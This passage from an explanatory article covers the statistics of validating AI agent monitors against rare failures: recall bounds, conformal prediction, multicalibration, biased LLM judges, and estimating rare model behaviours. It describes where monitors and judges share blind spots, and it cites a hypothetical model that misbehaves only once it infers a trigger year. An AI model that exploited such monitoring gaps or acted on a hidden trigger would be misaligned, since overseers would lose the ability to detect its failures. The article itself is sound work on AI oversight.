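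For recall, each failure is a trial, and the event is the monitor missing it. Showing 99% recall takes 299 failures without a miss. At one failure per million tasks, the agent would have to run about 300 million tasks to produce that many failures, which is 30 times the number of tasks in its record. Each miss during the test raises the number of failures needed.

| Recall to show | Failures needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
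|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |

If the monitor catches 9 of the 10 failures in the agent's record, we can be 95% confident that its recall is above about 61%. With only ten failures, the failure rate is also uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per million.

These bounds assume that the test failures are independent and come from the same source as the failures that will occur in use. They also assume that the builders did not use the test failures to train the monitor or choose its threshold.

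Builders can also bound the rate of undetected failures without measuring recall. To show that fewer than one task in 10 million contains an undetected failure, they need about 30 million tasks in which a trusted check finds none. The number needed is the same whether undetected failures are rare because the monitor is good or because the agent seldom fails. Checking only the tasks that the monitor did not flag hardly reduces the checking, because a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate leaves 99.9% of tasks unflagged.

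### Why an average can hide a rare group

A monitor with 99% recall can miss every failure of a kind that makes up 1% of all failures. To show 90% recall on that kind, the monitor has to catch 29 such failures without a miss. To get those 29, the builders would have to collect about 2,900 failures from 2.9 billion tasks.

Some methods appear to need far fewer examples because they guarantee only an average catch rate. In *conformal prediction*, builders could score nine failures that the monitor has not seen in training and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score. The next failure is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold. The monitor therefore has at least a 90% chance of catching it, whatever the distribution of scores.

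Nine failures are enough here, instead of 29, because the 90% is also an average over all the sets of nine failures the builders might have collected. One such set in 20 gives a threshold with a recall below about 72%. The guarantee does not cover false alarms or each kind of failure separately. If all nine failures are deletions, the threshold may be far too high to catch overwrites.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses this for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown number, such as a patient's response to a drug. A method whose intervals contain the true number 90% of the time on average may still be wrong for a whole subgroup of patients. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, had proved that when inputs vary continuously, a method can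 guarantee 90% coverage at every input for every distribution only if its intervals are infinitely long on average.

A finite record almost never contains a case with exactly the same input as a new case, so the record would look the same whatever the outcome at that input. Because no record can rule out failures at a particular reading, a monitor that guaranteed 90% recall at every possible reading would have to raise an alarm with 90% probability on practically every task.

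Assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes makes the guarantee achievable in the limit as the record grows. Builders who do not want to assume this could settle for a guarantee that covers only the kinds of failure that make up at least 1% of all failures. An overall recall of 99.9% ensures at least 90% recall on each of these kinds, because missing more than a tenth of such a kind would mean missing more than 0.1% of all failures. According to the table, showing 99.9% recall takes 2,995 failures without a miss. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that even relaxed targets are inherently difficult without assumptions about the distribution.

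*Multicalibration* limits the guarantee to a list of possibly overlapping groups that the builders choose in advance. It applies to monitors that output a probability of failure. Among tasks in the same group with the same predicted probability, the share that fail must be within a set tolerance of that probability.

The number of logged tasks needed depends mostly on the size of the groups. Suppose one task in 10,000 uses an unusual backup tool, and the monitor gives each of these tasks a 1% probability of failure. Confirming that figure to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 tasks that use the tool, so the builders need a log of about 380 million tasks. If the tool is ten times rarer, they need 3.8 billion. The number of groups matters much less, since checking 100 groups of this kind at once only about triples the number of tasks needed from each.

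However, multicalibration does not ensure good recall. If the groups do not overlap, a monitor can be multicalibrated by giving every task the average failure rate of its group. These probabilities are correct on average, but they do not distinguish failing tasks from normal ones in the same group.

### When a model supplies the labels

All these tests require knowing which tasks failed. People cannot check 300 million tasks, so builders often have a language model judge them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors of such judges, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer position. Most evaluations treat the verdicts as true or adjust them by rules of thumb. The paper's method instead includes the judge's recall and false-alarm rate in the estimate.

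The basic idea is simple. If the judge has recall r and false-alarm rate f, it flags a share r·p + f·(1 − p) of all tasks. Solving for the failure rate gives

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

This works well for common failures. If r is 90%, f is 5% and the judge flags 22% of tasks, the failure rate p is 20%. But for the data-loss agent, nearly all alarms from a judge with a 0.1% false-alarm rate are false. To separate the failures from the false alarms, the builders would need to know f to within about 1 in 10 million. Measuring f that precisely would take around 400 billion normal tasks with true labels, and measuring p directly would take far less labeling.

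A judge can also make a monitor's recall look better than it is by missing the same failures as the monitor. Suppose the agent fails 100 times, the judge recognises 75 of the failures, and the monitor flags 70, all of them among those 75. The measured recall is 70/75, or 93%, but the true recall is 70%. The judge and the monitor are likely to share errors like this if they come from similar models.

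Builders can correct a judge's bias with a small set of true labels. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

In the simplest setting, each case is either a failure or not, and the builders want to estimate the failure rate. They have true labels for a random sample and the judge's verdicts for as many cases as they like. They average the verdicts over all the cases and add the average of truth minus verdict in the labelled sample. With the best weighting, the number of true labels needed is 1 − ρ² times the number needed without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.

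The data-loss agent shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the agent fails 10 times and the judge makes at least 10 errors on the same tasks. If the judge flags T of the failures, it misses 10 − T, so at least T of its errors are false alarms. At most half of its alarms are therefore true. For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the judge's recall multiplied by the share of its alarms that are true, so ρ² cannot exceed about one half, and the builders still need at least half of the labels.

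To be more accurate than the agent, a judge would have to be wrong on fewer than one task in a million. A realistic judge reduces the number of labels needed by far less than half. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, ρ² is about 0.0008, so the reduction is less than 0.1%.

This limit applies to labels on randomly chosen tasks, and builders can do better by choosing which tasks to check. If they use about 9% of their labels on the tasks that the judge flags, which are only 0.1% of all tasks, they need about an eighth as many labels to estimate the failure rate equally well. Most of those labels go toward looking for failures that the judge missed. Builders most need to find these failures, because a similar monitor may well have missed them too.

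### Estimating rates too low to sample

*Low-probability estimation* aims to measure how often a model does something without waiting for it to happen in ordinary sampling. It requires an exactly specified input distribution and a precise definition of the event.

The main black-box approach is importance sampling. Suppose an agent fails only if two particular words appear in two particular places, each independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that the failure rate is one in a million. A tester who suspects those words can draw inputs in which each appears half the time, so that a quarter of the inputs cause a failure. These inputs are rarer in the original distribution by a factor of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million, so the tester gives each failure that weight. The estimated failure rate is then a quarter of 4 in a million, or one in a million, which is correct. A tester who does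 not suspect the words will probably see no failures and estimate a rate of zero.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, tests two versions of importance sampling. One samples individual words more often if they make the rare output more likely. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of words that matter only together.

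They compared these with a method that uses the model's internals. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and splits each vector of final-layer activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the rare output. Suppose the output requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual in 1 case in 1,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would probably not contain the output at all, but it would contain about 65 unusual examples of each part. These combine into about 4,300 of the 4.3 billion artificial activations, which gives an estimate of one in a million. The calculation is correct only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

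The test used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would rank a given token highest as its next output, on inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words. The true probabilities, which the researchers found by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

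The score for each estimate is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average score over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
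| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, single words | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, but its best result on the four-layer model was still about as bad as overestimating every probability tenfold. Giving the recombination method many more samples helped only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption.

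They still think estimates from internals are worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be infeasible. For example, a model might compute a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled binary code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody can find an input whose code starts with 200 zeros, but treating the code as random gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only once it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write documents that lead it to that conclusion, but a method that reads internals might identify the separate checks the model makes and estimate how often they would all succeed.

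No existing method can show that a monitor catches very rare failures for a large model. In the 2025 talk, Hilton reported that the group had moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. The group conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that later work on wide random networks outperformed sampling for some rare events. Those networks were untrained, and their inputs followed a simple bell-shaped distribution.

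Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. The score is infinite when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Builders cannot do this in practice, because they are still trying to find the true probabilities.

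Parulekar and Liu's alternative score stays finite at zero and has a parameter that sets how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At 1.5, it penalizes the two about equally. At 2, it nearly matches the earlier score, which penalizes a tenfold underestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

Their new estimator uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. In a simple version, the tester starts with 1,000 random activations and keeps the 100 that come closest to producing the rare output. The tester then copies these survivors and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it further from the output than the furthest survivor. If the copies first produce the output after six rounds, its probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The process takes thousands of evaluations instead of millions.

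When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate. For a monitor, the choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a real risk than to investigate a false one.

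Splitting draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, so its estimates can be wrong if the fit is poor for extreme values. It may also find activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu describe splitting as a diagnostic method that does not certify safety.

The true rates are also less certain for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of one in a billion is expected only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. The larger limitation is that both papers study single tokens and inputs made of independent tokens, which are much simpler than an event like data loss during a long task.

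### Rare answers to ordinary requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate a different kind of rarity. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same request harmlessly thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

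To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from a blend of the unsafe version and the original, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original than under the blend. This is importance sampling over answers instead of inputs, and it requires access to the model's weights. The estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

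That is also roughly the lowest rate the comparison could test, because a single harmful answer in 10,000 samples gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, and the researchers excluded requests for which they found none. Some of their estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, but the experiment does not confirm them. If the unsafe version seldom produces a particular kind of harmful answer, the estimate will usually be too low. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that its mistakes also affect the estimates.

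The probabilities were also very sensitive to wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, a paraphrase that wasn't meant to trick the model raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The failure rate for one exact wording of a request therefore gives little information about the rate across all the ways users might phrase it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the risk from many future requests by studying, in a smaller test, the requests most likely to produce the behaviour in question. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest probability of producing the behaviour grows as the number of requests increases.

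Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent of 10 halved when the number of requests grew tenfold. If this continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. In practice, they fitted the relationship to the ten riskiest test requests.

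Researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, the behaviour they forecast was a model producing one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate its exact probability without sampling answers. They used up to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler forecast, which assumed a bell-shaped distribution for all requests, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

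The method assumes that future requests will come from the same distribution as the test requests, which is doubtful if attackers adapt. It also assumes that the riskiest test requests are enough to predict how the risk will grow. The second assumption can fail completely for a trigger phrase, because 1,000 test requests without the phrase give no information about the risk it poses.

The table shows how low a rate each group has checked against a known or separately measured value.

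| Work | What it estimates | Lowest rate checked | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | How often random inputs produce one token | About 1 in a billion | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same | About 1 in a billion | The same |
| Angell and colleagues | How often one request gets a harmful answer | About 1 in 10,000 | Five chat models |
| Jones and colleagues | How risky the worst of many requests will be | About 1 request in 100,000 | Claude models |

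No method has therefore passed a test at one failure per million on a realistic task with a large model.

### From a failure rate to a monitor's recall

All four methods estimate how often a model does something on a stated distribution. None of them measures a monitor. To calculate recall, builders need a second rate, the rate at which the model fails and the monitor stays silent:

recall = 1 − (rate of undetected failures / rate of all failures).

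Recall calculated from two separate estimates is very uncertain. Suppose the agent fails once in a million tasks and the monitor misses one failure in ten, so recall is 90%. If each estimate may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their ratio, the fraction of failures missed, may be wrong by a factor of nine. The calculated recall could then be anywhere from 10% to 99%.

A better approach is to use the same sample for both rates. Builders can collect failures by importance sampling, run the monitor on each one, and calculate the weighted share that it flags. An error that affects both rates equally then cancels out. Builders can also find the failures with a learned predictor, as Uesato and colleagues did, if they know how much more likely the search made each one.

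Unequal weights reduce what such a sample can show. Suppose the builders find 300 failures, but one of them carries half of the total weight because the search was much less likely to produce it than the others. The recall estimate is then about as uncertain as one from four independent failures. If the monitor flags the other 299 and misses that one, the estimated recall is 50%. An unweighted count would give 99.7%, which measures recall on the failures the search tends to find rather than on those that occur in use.

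Measuring both rates also requires a separate way to recognise failures. The Alignment Research Center defines the event whose probability it wants to estimate as an alarm from a hypothetical catastrophe detector, which it assumes takes too much computation to run on every output after training. If builders used the monitor itself as the detector, every failure it missed would count as a normal case, and its measured recall would always be 100%. They need a check that is more reliable than the monitor, but it can be much slower because they run it only on the test sample. For the data-loss agent, the before-and-after comparison of files would work if the builders then ask the user about every file that has disappeared.
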